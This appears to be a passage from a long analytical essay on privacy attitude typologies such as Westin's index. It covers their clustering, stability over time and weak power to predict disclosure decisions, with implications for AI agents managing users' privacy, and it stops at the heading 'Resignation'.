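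Romare, Karegar and Fischer-Hübner (2025), in *Towards Usable Privacy Management for IoT TAPs*, started from a better questionnaire. They studied services that link smart devices with rules such as "if I leave home, lock the door". They showed 301 people in the US and Europe four such rules, each with a privacy risk. With the door lock, for example, someone who collected the location data could predict when the house would be empty. Participants responded to the same eleven statements about each rule, and the team kept the six that worked best. These measured concern about confidentiality and control, and demand for transparency, each with a reliability of 0.84.

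Grouping the answers put 16 percent of participants in a "basic privacy" cluster, 65 percent in a "medium" one and 19 percent in a "high" one. The team hopes that services will use the six statements to assign new users to a cluster and suggest suitable settings. But when the team tried to predict participants' clusters from their answers about a single rule, balanced accuracy (the average success rate across the three clusters) was between 58 and 69 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Using the answers about all four rules raised it to 85 percent. A new user who responds to the six statements only once would therefore often get the wrong cluster, even though the questionnaire is reliable.

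### Types or scales

As their names suggest, those clusters look like the low, middle and high parts of one scale, so participants could also be described by their position on it. The clusters rank in the same order on all six statements. For example, average agreement that personal information may not stay confidential was 3.14 out of 5 in the basic cluster, 3.63 in the medium one and 4.28 in the high one. For wanting to know whether a company will sell the data, the averages were 3.28, 4.29 and 4.67. No cluster combines high concern about transparency with low concern about confidentiality, or the reverse. The three German groups also look like parts of one scale.

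Clustering can't show whether types exist, because it returns groups from any data. A program given the heights of 600 adults and asked for three groups will return short, medium and tall people. The sizes of the groups can also follow from the method. Dividing a bell curve into the three tightest possible groups puts about 27 percent of people in each outer group and 46 percent in the middle. The German study's groups contain 24, 47 and 28 percent. Real types could also have those sizes, but the German result is about what one would expect if there were no types.

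Researchers often choose the number of groups with a silhouette score, which compares how far each person is from their own group with how far they are from the nearest other one. If *a* is a person's average distance from the members of their own group and *b* their average distance from the members of the nearest other group, the score is:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the person could as easily belong to the neighboring group. Romare and colleagues tried dividing people into two to seven groups. Using two groups scored highest, at 0.31, and using three scored 0.21. At 0.21, a typical person is about 79 percent as far from the members of their own group as from the members of the neighboring group.

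The team chose three anyway, partly because of how the tree looked and partly because two groups would give a permission system too few settings. They note that the scores differ by only 5 percent of the range from −1 to 1. That comparison makes the gap look small, since 0.21 is about a third lower than 0.31. Three sets of permissions may still be more useful in a product than two, but that doesn't show that there are three kinds of users.

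The silhouette score also can't show whether dividing people into groups is better than leaving them undivided, because it needs at least two groups. A high score doesn't prove that the groups are real, either. If people are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half gives an average score of about 0.63, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence of two types. Scores tend to be lower for data with more dimensions, so the 0.31 is not directly comparable with this figure.

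Psychologists can test whether types exist by using taxometric methods, which Paul Meehl pioneered. One procedure ranks people by their score on one measure, divides the ranking at a series of points, and records how much the people above and below each point differ on average on a second measure. If there are two real types, the difference peaks near the point that best separates them. If people vary continuously, there is no such peak, and the difference tends to be smallest in the middle. Researchers have applied these methods mainly to personality and mental disorders, and have found continuous variation far more often than types. Privacy attitudes could be an exception, but Biselli and colleagues and Romare and colleagues clustered people's scores without first testing for types, so their results can't show whether privacy types exist.

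Types that are only stretches of a scale lose information. The simplest case is a median split, which divides people into a high half and a low half. If *Z* is a normally distributed score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and *D* is +1 for the high half and −1 for the low half, then:

correlation(*Z*, *D*) = average of |*Z*| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

When the score has a straight-line relationship with something else, such as how often a person refuses data requests, the split multiplies the correlation between the two by the same 0.80, so a correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.24. Variance explained (R²), the share of the differences between people that the score accounts for, falls from 9 percent to less than 6 percent, a loss of over a third. Using three groups loses less information. If the cuts are in the best places and each person receives the average score of their group, the correlation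 is multiplied by about 0.90.

An unreliable questionnaire weakens observed correlations even before anyone splits the scores into groups. A reliability of 0.55, like that of the German knowledge scale, multiplies correlations by about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55). A true correlation of 0.40 would then appear as about 0.30 on the full scale and 0.24 after a median split.

The loss is greater for some users than for others. Someone in the middle of a cluster gets settings designed for people much like them, but someone near a boundary may have more in common with people in the next cluster. With a silhouette score of 0.21, many people are near a boundary.

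Types would be worth using despite this drawback if they captured combinations that a single scale misses. The best candidate is the lazy expert, who has high knowledge but low motivation and so doesn't fit on a single scale from careless to careful. But separate scores for knowledge and motivation would describe that person just as well, and would also distinguish a slightly lazy expert from a very lazy one. Biselli and colleagues looked for groups in which knowledge and behavior diverged and found none, although their weak measure might have missed them.

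Having few types with short names makes them easier for people to read and remember. This simplification is unnecessary for a language model, because a developer who has a user's six answers can put all six in the prompt, including the one that differs from everyone else's in the "medium privacy" cluster.

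## Whether a person's type lasts

Westin used his index for nearly a decade to follow American opinion. For that purpose, the shares of the three types had to be comparable from one survey to the next, but individuals could change type. An agent that keeps "privacy pragmatist" in its prompt for three years depends on its user remaining that type, regardless of the national shares.

Individuals may change types even if each type's share stays the same from one survey to the next. Suppose 340 people in a group of 1,000 are fundamentalists. Over a year, 90 of them become pragmatists and 90 pragmatists become fundamentalists. A second survey would again find that 34 percent are fundamentalists, although more than a quarter of the original fundamentalists have become pragmatists.

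### The shares across surveys

Woodruff and colleagues compared two of Westin's surveys with three samples that they collected in early 2014, using the same three statements and the same scoring rule:

| Survey | Respondents | Fundamentalist | Pragmatist | Unconcerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westin, 2001 | 1,529 members of an online polling panel | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| Westin, 2003 | Not known | 26% | 64% | 10% |
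| Google survey, January 2014 | 1,500 web users | 38% | 57% | 6% |
| Google survey, February 2014 | 1,000 web users | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| Mechanical Turk, January and February 2014 | 884 people who do small online tasks for pay | 49% | 40% | 10% |

The fundamentalists' share seems to fall by 8 points and then rise by as much as 23, but much of the rise depends on who answered. The three samples from 2014 are only weeks apart, yet the share is 11 or 12 points higher among the Mechanical Turk workers than among the web users. Samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about 4 points by chance. Without the Mechanical Turk sample, the 2014 results look much like those from 2001.

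The reason the workers differed is less clear. They were young. About 59 percent said they were under 35, and fewer than 1 percent said they were 65 or over. But neither age nor any other demographic trait predicted type within the sample, so adjusting for age might not close the gap. The setting may also have mattered. The workers rated the three statements as part of an 18-minute questionnaire that included three other measures of privacy concern, while the web users answered a very short survey to access paid content. Woodruff and colleagues leave open whether the workers are a biased sample or a better reflection of the national mood.

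The fall between 2001 and 2003 is more likely to reflect a real change, because the same polling company ran both surveys. But without details of the 2003 sample, we can't rule out that this fall also came from a difference in respondents.

Differences in wording explain little of the variation within the table, but they limit which other surveys belong there. When Woodruff and colleagues replaced "companies" and "businesses" with names such as Amazon and Visa, people tended to become less worried. Westin's earlier indices also used different questions. His 1990 index, as Inverardi and colleagues describe it, asked four questions and put anyone who gave exactly two worried answers in the middle group. If people answered by tossing a coin, that rule would put 37.5 percent in the middle group, compared with 75 percent under the later rule. Westin's round figures from 2002 don't fit the table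 well, since they put 20 percent of people in the unconcerned group, at least twice the share in 2001 or 2003. He may have been summarizing older surveys.

The share of people in each type can also stay the same while their opinions change. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Woodruff and colleagues had run a pilot of their survey that April, so they could compare answers from before and after. Worry about lost control and weak laws rose by about 0.08 points on the four-point scale, a marginally significant change, but the shares of the types did not change significantly. People had mostly moved from "somewhat" to "strongly", which count the same under the scoring rule.

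A developer who simulates a population to test an agent therefore has no single correct mix of types to use. It would be safer to run the test twice, once with 26 percent fundamentalists and once with 49 percent, and see whether the result changes.

### Asking the same people again

No published study appears to have given the three Westin statements to the same people twice and counted how many got the same type both times. Woodruff and colleagues ran their survey twice, but they excluded anyone who had taken the first survey from the second.

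Evidence on individuals has to come from other measures of privacy concern, but their developers have rarely retested the same people either. *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns (IUIPC)* (Groß, 2021) examines a widely used ten-question scale about control over personal data, awareness of how companies use it, and its collection. The study covers 1,031 people in three separate samples and tests reliability only within one sitting. This doesn't show whether a person's level of concern lasts, because someone could answer all ten questions consistently in both January and June but express much less concern in June.

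The best evidence on change over time comes from a German panel. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2021), in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, analyzed questionnaires that 1,403 internet users completed three times, six months apart, from May 2014 to May 2015. Six questions measured general concern, for example about intelligence services collecting data or strangers obtaining it. Participants also said how often they disclosed ten kinds of information online, such as their phone number or medical details, and how sensible they thought it was to disclose each one. The correlations between a person's earlier and later answers were:

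| Measure | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| General concern | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Attitude to disclosing the ten kinds of information | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.57 |
| How often they disclosed them | 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.62 |

General concern is the most stable of the three. Its correlation was 0.79 after six months and 0.78 after twelve, which suggests that people's answers fluctuated around a personal level that hardly moved during the year. If their concern had drifted, with each half-year's change adding to the last, the twelve-month correlation should have been about 0.62 (0.79 × 0.79). Inconsistent questions are an unlikely cause of the fluctuation, because reliability within each sitting was at least 0.95. Moods and recent news are more plausible causes.

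The panel may make people look more stable than they are. Of the 3,278 people who completed the first questionnaire, 2,021 completed the third, and the team then removed people who never used the internet or left too many questions blank. People who complete three questionnaires may also have more settled opinions than those who drop out. The year of the study was also fairly quiet, since it came after Snowden's disclosures and before the GDPR took effect in 2018. However, Dienlin and colleagues cite a study of web searches in which interest in privacy rose after the disclosures and returned to its earlier level within two weeks.

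### How a steady attitude gives an unsteady type

A scoring rule can turn small fluctuations into changes of type. Suppose each of a person's three answers on the Westin index has a 10 percent chance of crossing the midpoint, from agreement to disagreement or the reverse, when someone asks again. Suppose also that the answers cross independently. A fundamentalist keeps the type only if no answer crosses:

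0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

About 27 percent of fundamentalists would therefore get a new type, although their attitudes have barely changed. On average, only 0.3 of each person's three answers would have crossed. Nearly all of those who changed type would become pragmatists, and only one fundamentalist in 1,000 would become unconcerned.

Pragmatists would look much steadier. They change type if only the answer that differs from the other two crosses (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081), or if the other two cross and it does not (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009), so 91 percent would keep their type. With the shares from 2001, about 83 percent of all respondents would keep theirs, mainly because "pragmatist" covers most of the possible combinations of answers. Anyone who gets a good retest result for the Westin types would need to check whether it has the same cause.

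The 10 percent is an assumption, and it can't be right for everyone. Ana, the invented fundamentalist, answered "somewhat" to all three statements, so each of her answers is one step from the midpoint. If each had a 20 percent chance of crossing it, she would have only a 51 percent chance of keeping her type. Many people are probably like her, since the most common answer to each statement among the Mechanical Turk workers was the milder of the two worried ones.

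Longer questionnaires don't remove the problem. Suppose scores on the German measure of concern followed a bell curve and a developer cut them into three equal groups. With a correlation of 0.79, about 64 percent of people would be in the same group when they answered again. At each end, 71 percent would stay in their group, compared with half of those in the middle, who can leave in either direction. About 2 percent of people would move from one end to the other. These figures are rough because the real scores lean toward high concern, but they show how much instability the cuts can add to a fairly stable score.

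### Storing a type for years

How long a stored type remains usable depends on whether answers fluctuate around a fixed level or drift. If they fluctuate, a fundamentalist in the 10 percent example has a 73 percent chance of getting the same type again, whether after one year or five. If they drift, so that each answer has a 10 percent chance of crossing every year and stays where it lands until it crosses again, the chance after five years is about 29 percent.

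The German panel supports the idea that people's types fluctuate, but its evidence covers only one year. There is less evidence over longer periods, though 92 percent of people in *PRISM-X* still endorsed their own written preferences after two years, and Fawaz and colleagues found that personas based on attitudes become outdated relatively slowly.

A developer might respond by asking users the three questions every year. It would be better to keep the dated answers and average them than to replace the old type with the new one. If answers only fluctuate, the new type is no more accurate than the old one. Ana could have an agent that refuses requests one year and weighs costs and benefits the next, without having changed her mind about anything. With a correlation of 0.79 between sittings, the average of three sittings would correlate at about 0.92 with the average of another three.

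Averaging would be a mistake when something has really changed, such as the law. A German's 2014 answer about legal protection would describe the rules before the GDPR.

Even a type that never changed could be a poor guide to an agent's decisions. In the German panel, general concern was the most stable measure but by far the worst predictor of how much people said they disclosed a year later. Its correlation with later disclosure was only −0.08, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance. The correlation was 0.41 (17 percent of the variance) for people's attitudes to disclosing the ten kinds of information, and 0.62 (38 percent) for their earlier disclosures.

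Updating the measure of concern would not have helped much. When people were more concerned than usual, they disclosed slightly less than usual (a correlation of −0.10), and Dienlin and colleagues found no effect on disclosure six months later.

Specific attitudes probably did better because they were about the same information that people disclosed. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, since participants rated the same ten items both times and reported their own behavior, which people often remember badly. The ten items also don't specify who receives the information. Someone who thinks it sensible to disclose medical details online may be thinking of a doctor's website, and an agent that relied on that answer could tell a client the name of the clinic.

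## How well privacy types predict decisions

When Woodruff and colleagues surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in 2014, Westin's privacy types did not differ significantly in how likely they said they were to accept a hypothetical offer for their medical records. A marketing company would give them $1,000 and free genetic testing in exchange for the rights to all their medical records, present and future. The company could resell or publish the records, with or without the person's name. Westin's descriptions suggest that fundamentalists would refuse this offer and many of the unconcerned would accept it.

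### Twenty scenarios and 74 outcomes

The offer was one of 20 scenarios in a study with two parts. In the first part, 1,000 workers answered the questions on privacy concern, including Westin's, and nine personality questionnaires. The team dropped 27 people for careless answers, then waited a week so that the rest would remember the first questionnaire less clearly. The 884 who came back for the second part each imagined themselves in three random scenarios. In one, a website offered free investment advice in exchange for details of their income and credit history. Others involved a store's loyalty card and an app on which friends post their locations publicly. Participants rated how likely they would be to go along, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 5 ("extremely likely"). Each scenario received about 128 answers.

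Participants then saw three possible outcomes of each scenario and answered again for each one, as if they knew it would be the only outcome. For example, the medical records might help cure a disease that nobody in the family has, or the person might lose a job because of a misleading genetic result. The team wrote 74 outcomes in all. Two people can respond differently to a request because they expect different outcomes, or because they would mind the same outcome to different degrees. Once the outcome is fixed, expectations matter much less, so differences between the types should mostly reflect how much people mind the outcome.

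The types differed in four of the 20 scenarios by the usual standard, a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the types were alike.) Twenty such tests would produce about one false positive on average if the types were alike, so the team applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. None of the 20 scenarios met the stricter threshold of 0.0025, and none of the 74 outcomes met the corrected threshold for 74 tests. The share of variance explained by type (R²) ranged from 0 to 7 percent across the scenarios, with a mean of 2 percent.

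In the pooled answers, the types had little to do with willingness to disclose. Fundamentalists made up about half of the sample and gave just over half of the answers at each end of the scale. Westin's statements are about how companies treat consumers, but the types predicted answers no better in the three scenarios on that subject than in the 11 unrelated ones. The April 2013 pilot, about the same size, gave largely similar results.

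### What an R² of 2 percent means

An R² of 2 percent barely improves a prediction. Someone who knows nothing about a participant does best to predict the average answer. If they learn the participant's type, they can predict that type's average instead, and their typical error shrinks to √(1 − R²) of what it was:

√(1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.99

The error falls by 1 percent. If predictions were typically off by 1.30 points on the five-point scale, they would now be off by 1.29.

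Even this is too generous, because some of the 2 percent comes from chance. Three groups of people never have exactly the same average, even if someone assigns the groups by drawing lots. With 128 people, the R² to expect from lots is:

(groups − 1) / (people − 1) = 2 / 127 ≈ 1.6 percent

That leaves about 0.4 percent of the variance for the types themselves. The p-values printed for the individual scenarios imply a somewhat higher mean R², about 2.7 percent, in which case the types would explain about 1 percent. The difference hardly matters to a developer, since the type leaves around 99 percent of the variance unexplained either way.

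The types probably matter in at least some scenarios. If they were irrelevant in all 20, four or more scenarios would have p-values below 0.05 less than 2 percent of the time. Nine of the 74 outcomes also had p-values below 0.05, compared with about four expected by chance, although these results are not independent because the same people rated several outcomes. However, the tests only detect differences between the types' averages, whatever their order. A scenario in which fundamentalists were the most willing to disclose would count as much as one in which they were the least willing, and Woodruff and colleagues describe the averages as overlapping and crossing.

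### What the study could have missed

The study had little power to detect an effect in any single scenario. With 128 people and a significance threshold of 0.0025, the types had to explain about 9 percent of the observed variance (R²) to reach significance. If they truly accounted for 5 percent of the variance in some scenario, the study had only about a one in five chance of detecting it. An 80 percent chance would have required a true figure of around 12 percent. So the types may still modestly predict decisions in a few of these scenarios.

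The 20 scenarios together are much more informative than any one alone. If the types accounted for 5 percent of the variance in every scenario, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 99 percent, and the mean R² would be above 6 percent, but it was only 2 percent. The study therefore makes it very unlikely that the types are even moderately useful across all the scenarios.

Types can also have a low R² and still help predict the decisions of a small group. Only about 14 of the 128 people in a typical scenario were unconcerned. If they were half a standard deviation more willing to disclose than everyone else, and fundamentalists and pragmatists were alike, the average unconcerned person would be more willing than 69 percent of the others. An agent could use that difference, but the R² would be only about 2.4 percent because the group is so small. The pooled answers make this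 unlikely as a general pattern. The unconcerned were 11 percent of the sample and gave 8 or 9 percent of the answers at each end of the scale. If they were much more willing to disclose, they would have given a larger share of the answers at the willing end.

These results concern what people said they would do. A participant who is sure they would refuse $1,000 for their medical records might accept a real offer. But the types would probably not predict real behavior any better. Attitudes and intentions are both measured by questionnaire, and people who like to seem careful can seem careful in both, so the two should agree more closely than attitudes and actions do. Woodruff and colleagues say they cannot recommend the types for predicting either intentions or reactions to consequences.

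### Better rules, brand names and other predictors

Westin's scoring rule ignores how strongly people agree, so the problem might be the rule rather than the three statements. To test this, Woodruff and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the participants into three new groups based on their full four-point answers. All 108 unconcerned participants ended up in the same group, along with 52 pragmatists. Of the 475 fundamentalists, 146 moved to the middle group.

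The team then worked out simple rules that roughly reproduce the new groups. Anyone who strongly disagrees that the law protects people is a fundamentalist, and so is anyone who strongly agrees that consumers have lost control and distrusts businesses. Of the rest, those who disagree that consumers have lost control are unconcerned, and everyone else is a pragmatist. These rules classify the four invented respondents from earlier more sensibly. Carla, who strongly distrusts companies, becomes a fundamentalist, and the milder Ana becomes a pragmatist. Dev, who trusts companies and feels in control, is now classed as unconcerned instead of sharing a type with Carla.

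But the new groups predicted hardly any better. They differed significantly in one scenario out of 20 and one outcome out of 74. Using the three answers directly, without groups, didn't help much either. Together they explained an average of 4.2 percent of the variance in reactions to the outcomes, but with three predictors and about 100 people, chance alone would produce nearly 3 percent. The answers contain so little information about these decisions that no way of scoring them is likely to do much better.

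More specific statements might be more informative. In the web survey of February 2014, another 5,000 people saw versions of the statements that named Amazon, PayPal, Safeway, Visa or Walmart. With Walmart, the share of fundamentalists fell from 37 to 34 percent and the share of the unconcerned rose from 5 to 16 percent, while with Amazon the shares were 18 and 25 percent. Trust in the company had the largest effect on people's answers, though it didn't fully explain the differences between brands. The survey included no scenarios, so it can't show whether someone's type "for Amazon" predicts what they would tell Amazon. Still, the results show that an agent could be following the wrong type when it deals with a company its user trusts.

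In Woodruff and colleagues' study, the types did reflect some real differences, since fundamentalists differed from the others on several personality measures, such as how much weight they give to purity and authority in moral questions. But the gaps were at most 0.4 standard deviations, and personality hardly predicted willingness to disclose. Extraversion and two measures of how freely people talk about themselves had detectable effects, though a one-point change in any of them shifted willingness by less than a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. Age, income and other demographic traits did no better, and the longer privacy questionnaires had only small effects that did not seem robust.

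People's views of the particular situation mattered more than their privacy type. Willingness to disclose fell by 0.33 points for each extra point of perceived risk. It rose by 0.17 for each extra point in how likely people thought they were to be in that situation, and by 0.15 for each point of personal advantage. A model with all the measured variables, which also allowed for differences between people and between scenarios, accounted for 59 percent of the variance. That figure somewhat overstates how well the ratings predict decisions, because participants judged the risk in the same set of questions, and a person who has just said they would refuse has a reason to call the request risky. An agent also wouldn't have these ratings unless it asked the user about each request, and it could ask for the decision instead.

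### Requests for location, purchases and a credit card form

Earlier researchers had tested the types on narrower questions. In 2005, Sunny Consolvo, who later worked on the 2014 study, and her colleagues reported on what people would tell friends, relatives and other social contacts about their location. The most important factors were who was asking, why, and how much detail would be useful to that person. Participants were typically willing to give either the most useful level of detail or nothing. According to Woodruff and colleagues, the Westin types did not predict the responses well. For example, a fundamentalist might well tell a spouse exactly where they are, and someone unconcerned about companies might tell their boss nothing.

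Jensen and Potts, also in 2005, asked people whether they would buy from online stores in invented scenarios. The types correlated inconsistently with these decisions. Jensen and Potts assigned the types with their own instrument, so the study is a weaker test of Westin's three statements, but it still tests the idea behind them.

In 2008, King and Hoofnagle asked Californians about police access to location data from people's phones. They found that the views of fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned did not match Westin's descriptions of them. The survey measured specific attitudes, which should be easier to predict than behavior. However, Westin's index is mainly about businesses, and a person can trust businesses with their data and still want the police to get a warrant.

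*Fairly truthful*, by Malheiros, Preibusch and Sasse, is the best test of actual disclosure. In early 2013, the researchers invited 2,720 Mechanical Turk workers to fill in a form for Platixx, an invented bank that was supposedly about to launch a credit card. The form had its own logo and website, and participants believed they were giving their details to a company. Depending on the version, it asked 5, 10 or 15 questions, on topics such as income, debts, health and how many relatives had died during the person's childhood. Each version paid a fixed amount, however many questions participants left blank. Afterwards, the researchers invited participants to fill in a separate questionnaire, under University College London's name, that included the Westin statements.

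The test of the types used the version in which all 15 questions were optional. There was plenty of variation to predict, since the share of people who answered ranged from 55 percent for weekly spending to 75 percent for health. But neither fundamentalists nor pragmatists differed significantly from the unconcerned in how many questions they answered. The model explained only 4.2 percent of the variance, even with measures of materialism and of people's inclination to return favors included.

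Malheiros and colleagues treat this result as support for their prediction that the types would make no difference. The support is weak, because failing to find a difference is evidence of equality only if the study is large. At most 279 people took this version and passed the attention checks, and not all of them completed the follow-up. The study could easily have missed a difference between types that accounted for less than about 3 percent of the variance. Participants also responded to the Westin statements after filling in the form, so the form may have influenced their responses.

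A different measure predicted the same people's decisions better. In the follow-up, they rated how comfortable they were disclosing each of 36 kinds of personal information. Their average discomfort accounted for 5.6 percent of the variance in the number of questions they answered. This is still a poor predictor, but it takes the user only a few minutes to complete the ratings.

Perceived fairness was more useful for predicting whether people would answer individual questions. In 11 of the 15 cases, people who thought a question was fair to ask were more likely to answer it. The models for single questions, which also included effort, relevance and sometimes sensitivity, explained up to about 20 percent of the variation in disclosure. As with perceived risk, though, people gave these ratings after deciding whether to answer, and they may have called a question unfair partly to justify skipping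 it.

*Privacy Personas* (Dupree, Devries and colleagues, 2016) cites the poor record of earlier privacy categories in predicting decisions as a reason to group people by what they do instead. This approach produced five personas, including the lazy expert.

### Evidence of a small link

One survey seems to contradict these results. For *On-Line Behaviour of Users With Different Privacy Concerns*, Mekovec, Žajdela Hrustek and Pihir asked 436 people at Croatian companies in late 2015 how often they used the internet for ten kinds of activity. They used Westin's names for the types but assigned people to them by averaging their answers to three other questions about online privacy. Fundamentalists and the unconcerned differed significantly in four activities. For example, nearly 70 percent of the unconcerned used social networks frequently or very frequently, while half of the fundamentalists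 used them rarely or not at all. The survey found no significant difference between the two groups in the other six activities, which included banking, learning and politics.

The published test statistics (F values) make it possible to recalculate the p-values and work out the R²:

| Activity | Published p-value | Recalculated p-value | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 0.007 | 0.007 | 2.3% |
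| Buying and selling | 0.036 | 0.036 | 1.5% |
| Social networking | 0.049 | 0.049 | 1.4% |
| Searching for information | 0.005 | 0.087 | 1.1% |

The p-value for information searches looks like a mistake, and without it that difference isn't significant. The other three differences are significant only because Mekovec and colleagues did not correct for testing ten activities. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.005, and none of the three would meet it. The types account for 1 to 2 percent of the variance in these activities, similar to the figure in the American study. The two teams reached opposite conclusions mainly because only the American team corrected for multiple tests.

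The Croatian survey is also weaker evidence about disclosure. Only 1.8 percent of the people invited gave usable answers, and using the internet for entertainment isn't the same as handing over data. The comparison also doesn't adjust for age, so the pattern could arise just because younger people worry less and spend more time on social networks.

Studies that measure privacy concern on a scale, rather than sorting people into types, provide better evidence of a real link to behavior. A 2017 meta-analysis by Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar combined the results of 166 studies from 34 countries, covering about 75,000 people. People who were more concerned shared somewhat less information, were less likely to use online services, and took more steps to protect themselves. Concern did not predict whether people used social networks, which is another reason to be cautious about the Croatian result.

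The links were small, but with so many participants they were unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation between concern and sharing information was about −0.13, so concern explained about 1.7 percent of the variance in sharing. Dividing the concern scale into three groups would reduce this to about 1.4 percent at best. In the German panel, the correlation between general concern and disclosure a year later was also weak, at −0.08.

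These findings contradict the strong version of the privacy paradox, which is that concern is unrelated to behavior. But they would barely help an agent predict a user's decisions. Suppose half of all users would refuse a certain request, and the agent refuses it for the more concerned half of users and accepts it for the rest. With a correlation of 0.13, the agent would do what the user wanted about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

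Some typologies appear to predict decisions far better, but only because the outcome was used to form the types. In *Who Quits Privacy-Invasive Online Platform Operators?*, Hermes, Sutanrikulu and colleagues surveyed 1,433 people in five countries about leaving Google's browser and search engine or signing out of their accounts. They sorted people into 308 who leaned toward leaving, 367 who were attached to Google and 758 who were torn. The average intention to leave was more than two standard deviations higher among those who leaned toward leaving than among those attached to Google. But, as in the German clustering study, the program had used this measure to form the groups. To show that the types predict decisions, the researchers would have to sort people without asking about their intentions, then check six months later who had stopped using Google.

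## Why general attitudes miss particular decisions

Researchers have offered at least five explanations for the weak link between privacy types and decisions, and each would lead an agent to act differently. Suppose Ana, the invented fundamentalist who trusts neither businesses nor the law to protect her data, lets a weather app track her location all day. An agent that handles such requests for her has to interpret this choice before it answers the next request.

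### Questions that match the decision

Social psychologists found the same problem long before anyone studied online privacy. In 1937, Stephen Corey compared students' attitudes to cheating with how much they cheated. The correlation was only 0.02, even though, as Armitage and Christian point out, he used an established and reliable attitude scale.

The standard explanation is the compatibility principle, which holds that an attitude predicts an act well only when both are equally specific. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, describe attitudes and acts by their action, target, context and time. They reviewed earlier research and found strong links only where at least the action and the target matched. Ana's action is sharing her location, and its target is the weather app. The Westin statements match neither, since they don't mention anything Ana herself might do.

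The obvious remedy is to ask her about locations and weather apps. The German panel supports this, since specific attitudes predicted later disclosures far better than general concern did.

The principle also implies that a general attitude should predict a general pattern of behavior, because the peculiarities of single decisions partly cancel out in a total. If an attitude has a correlation of *r* with each of *k* decisions, and the decisions have an average correlation of *q* with one another, then:

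correlation with the total = *kr* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*q*)

If *r* is 0.13 and *q* is 0.10, the correlation with a total of ten decisions would be about 0.30. But the German measure of disclosure already combined ten kinds of information, and general concern barely predicted it. A defender of the principle could reply that the two measures had different targets, since some of the concern questions were about intelligence services and strangers, while the disclosures could be to anyone.

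Even when a survey question matches the act, people's answers can differ from what they do. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, describes a 2005 study by Acquisti and Grossklags of people who were highly concerned about the collection of details such as their name and address. Of these, 87.5 percent had signed up for a loyalty card under their real details. The question and the act involved the same information, but the question didn't mention the discounts that come with a card.

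### Who receives the data, and for what

Contextual integrity shows more exactly what a general question leaves out, because it judges a request by all five of its features, from the kind of data to the purpose. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* ties the norms for sharing information to contexts such as health and education, so the same information can pass properly in one and improperly in another. A family doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist in confidence, but sending it to the patient's employer would break the norm. Similarly, Ana may be happy for the app to use her location for forecasts but object strongly to the app selling it. A survey question about "companies" and "personal information" doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose, so she has to imagine them.

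Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, compared how context and Westin's types affect people's privacy judgments. In their factorial vignette survey, 569 respondents rated how well a series of short, described situations met their privacy expectations. The researchers systematically varied the recipient and the use of the data to estimate how much each detail shifted the ratings. A respondent's Westin type mattered little compared with these two details. Even respondents classed as unconcerned rated the situations, on average, as failing to meet their expectations, and people of all three types largely agreed on what violates privacy.

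A list of sensitive data, the usual alternative to user types, also did badly. Ratings of situations involving sensitive information depended heavily on who received it and why. A rule such as "never share health data" ignores both, so it would be crude in much the same way as a user type, and it would stop an agent from properly booking a doctor's appointment.

How much context seems to matter depends partly on the situations researchers choose. If some involve a hospital treating a patient and others a broker selling records, context will look decisive. Differences between people would count for more if the requests were nearly identical. Respondents also rated practices rather than making decisions. Still, the result for the unconcerned suggests that an agent that took "unconcerned" as permission to share could easily violate these people's expectations.

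When a phone asks Ana to share her "location," the request leaves out details that may affect her answer. *What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,500 people, who rated scenarios in which someone collected location data. In further surveys, people reacted much more strongly to tracking that revealed a place, such as home or work, than to tracking described as GPS coordinates. How long the tracking lasted stopped mattering once the scenario included what the collector had inferred from it. People objected most when the collector was a data broker.

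An agent could model the context, but it can't ask the user about every combination of features. If each of the five features had only ten possible values, there would be 100,000 kinds of request. Shared norms are a reasonable place to start, given how far the respondents agreed, but in the ETH Zurich study, models given no information about the individual user matched only about two-thirds of individual decisions.

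### Ignorance and haste

Ana may have allowed the tracking because she believed something false. Solove cites a survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues in which 75 percent of people wrongly thought that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other websites and companies. Kirsten Martin found that people thought a privacy notice protected them more than it did, because they read their own expectations into it. In another survey Solove cites, only 4.5 percent of people said they always read websites' privacy notices.

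If this is the problem, the agent should inform the user, though evidence is mixed on whether information changes people's choices. Solove reports that Hoofnagle and Urban found that pragmatists decided more like fundamentalists once they learned that the legal protections they had assumed did not exist. But in a 2019 study of smartphone apps, participants with technical backgrounds and an above-average understanding of the risks still would not pay for privacy. That study is only a partial guide to what an agent should do, because people who won't pay to refuse a request might be glad to have an agent refuse it for free.

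People may also know enough but not stop to think. *Unpacking the Intention-Behavior Gap in Privacy Decision Making* compares what people said they would disclose to smart devices with what they disclosed when they had to decide. They disclosed less than they had said they would, but the difference vanished when the researchers asked them to think about the decision's pros and cons. This request contained no new facts about the devices, so prompting people to consider both sides was apparently enough. An agent could do the same before an important disclosure, but doing so before every disclosure would soon produce the privacy fatigue that the agent was supposed to prevent.

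*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports an online field experiment and attributes the apparent inconsistency between people's privacy attitudes and behavior to structural uncertainty about risk. An agent can't remove all of that uncertainty. It can tell Ana what the app's privacy policy permits, but not what a future buyer will infer from five years of her movements.

### Resignation

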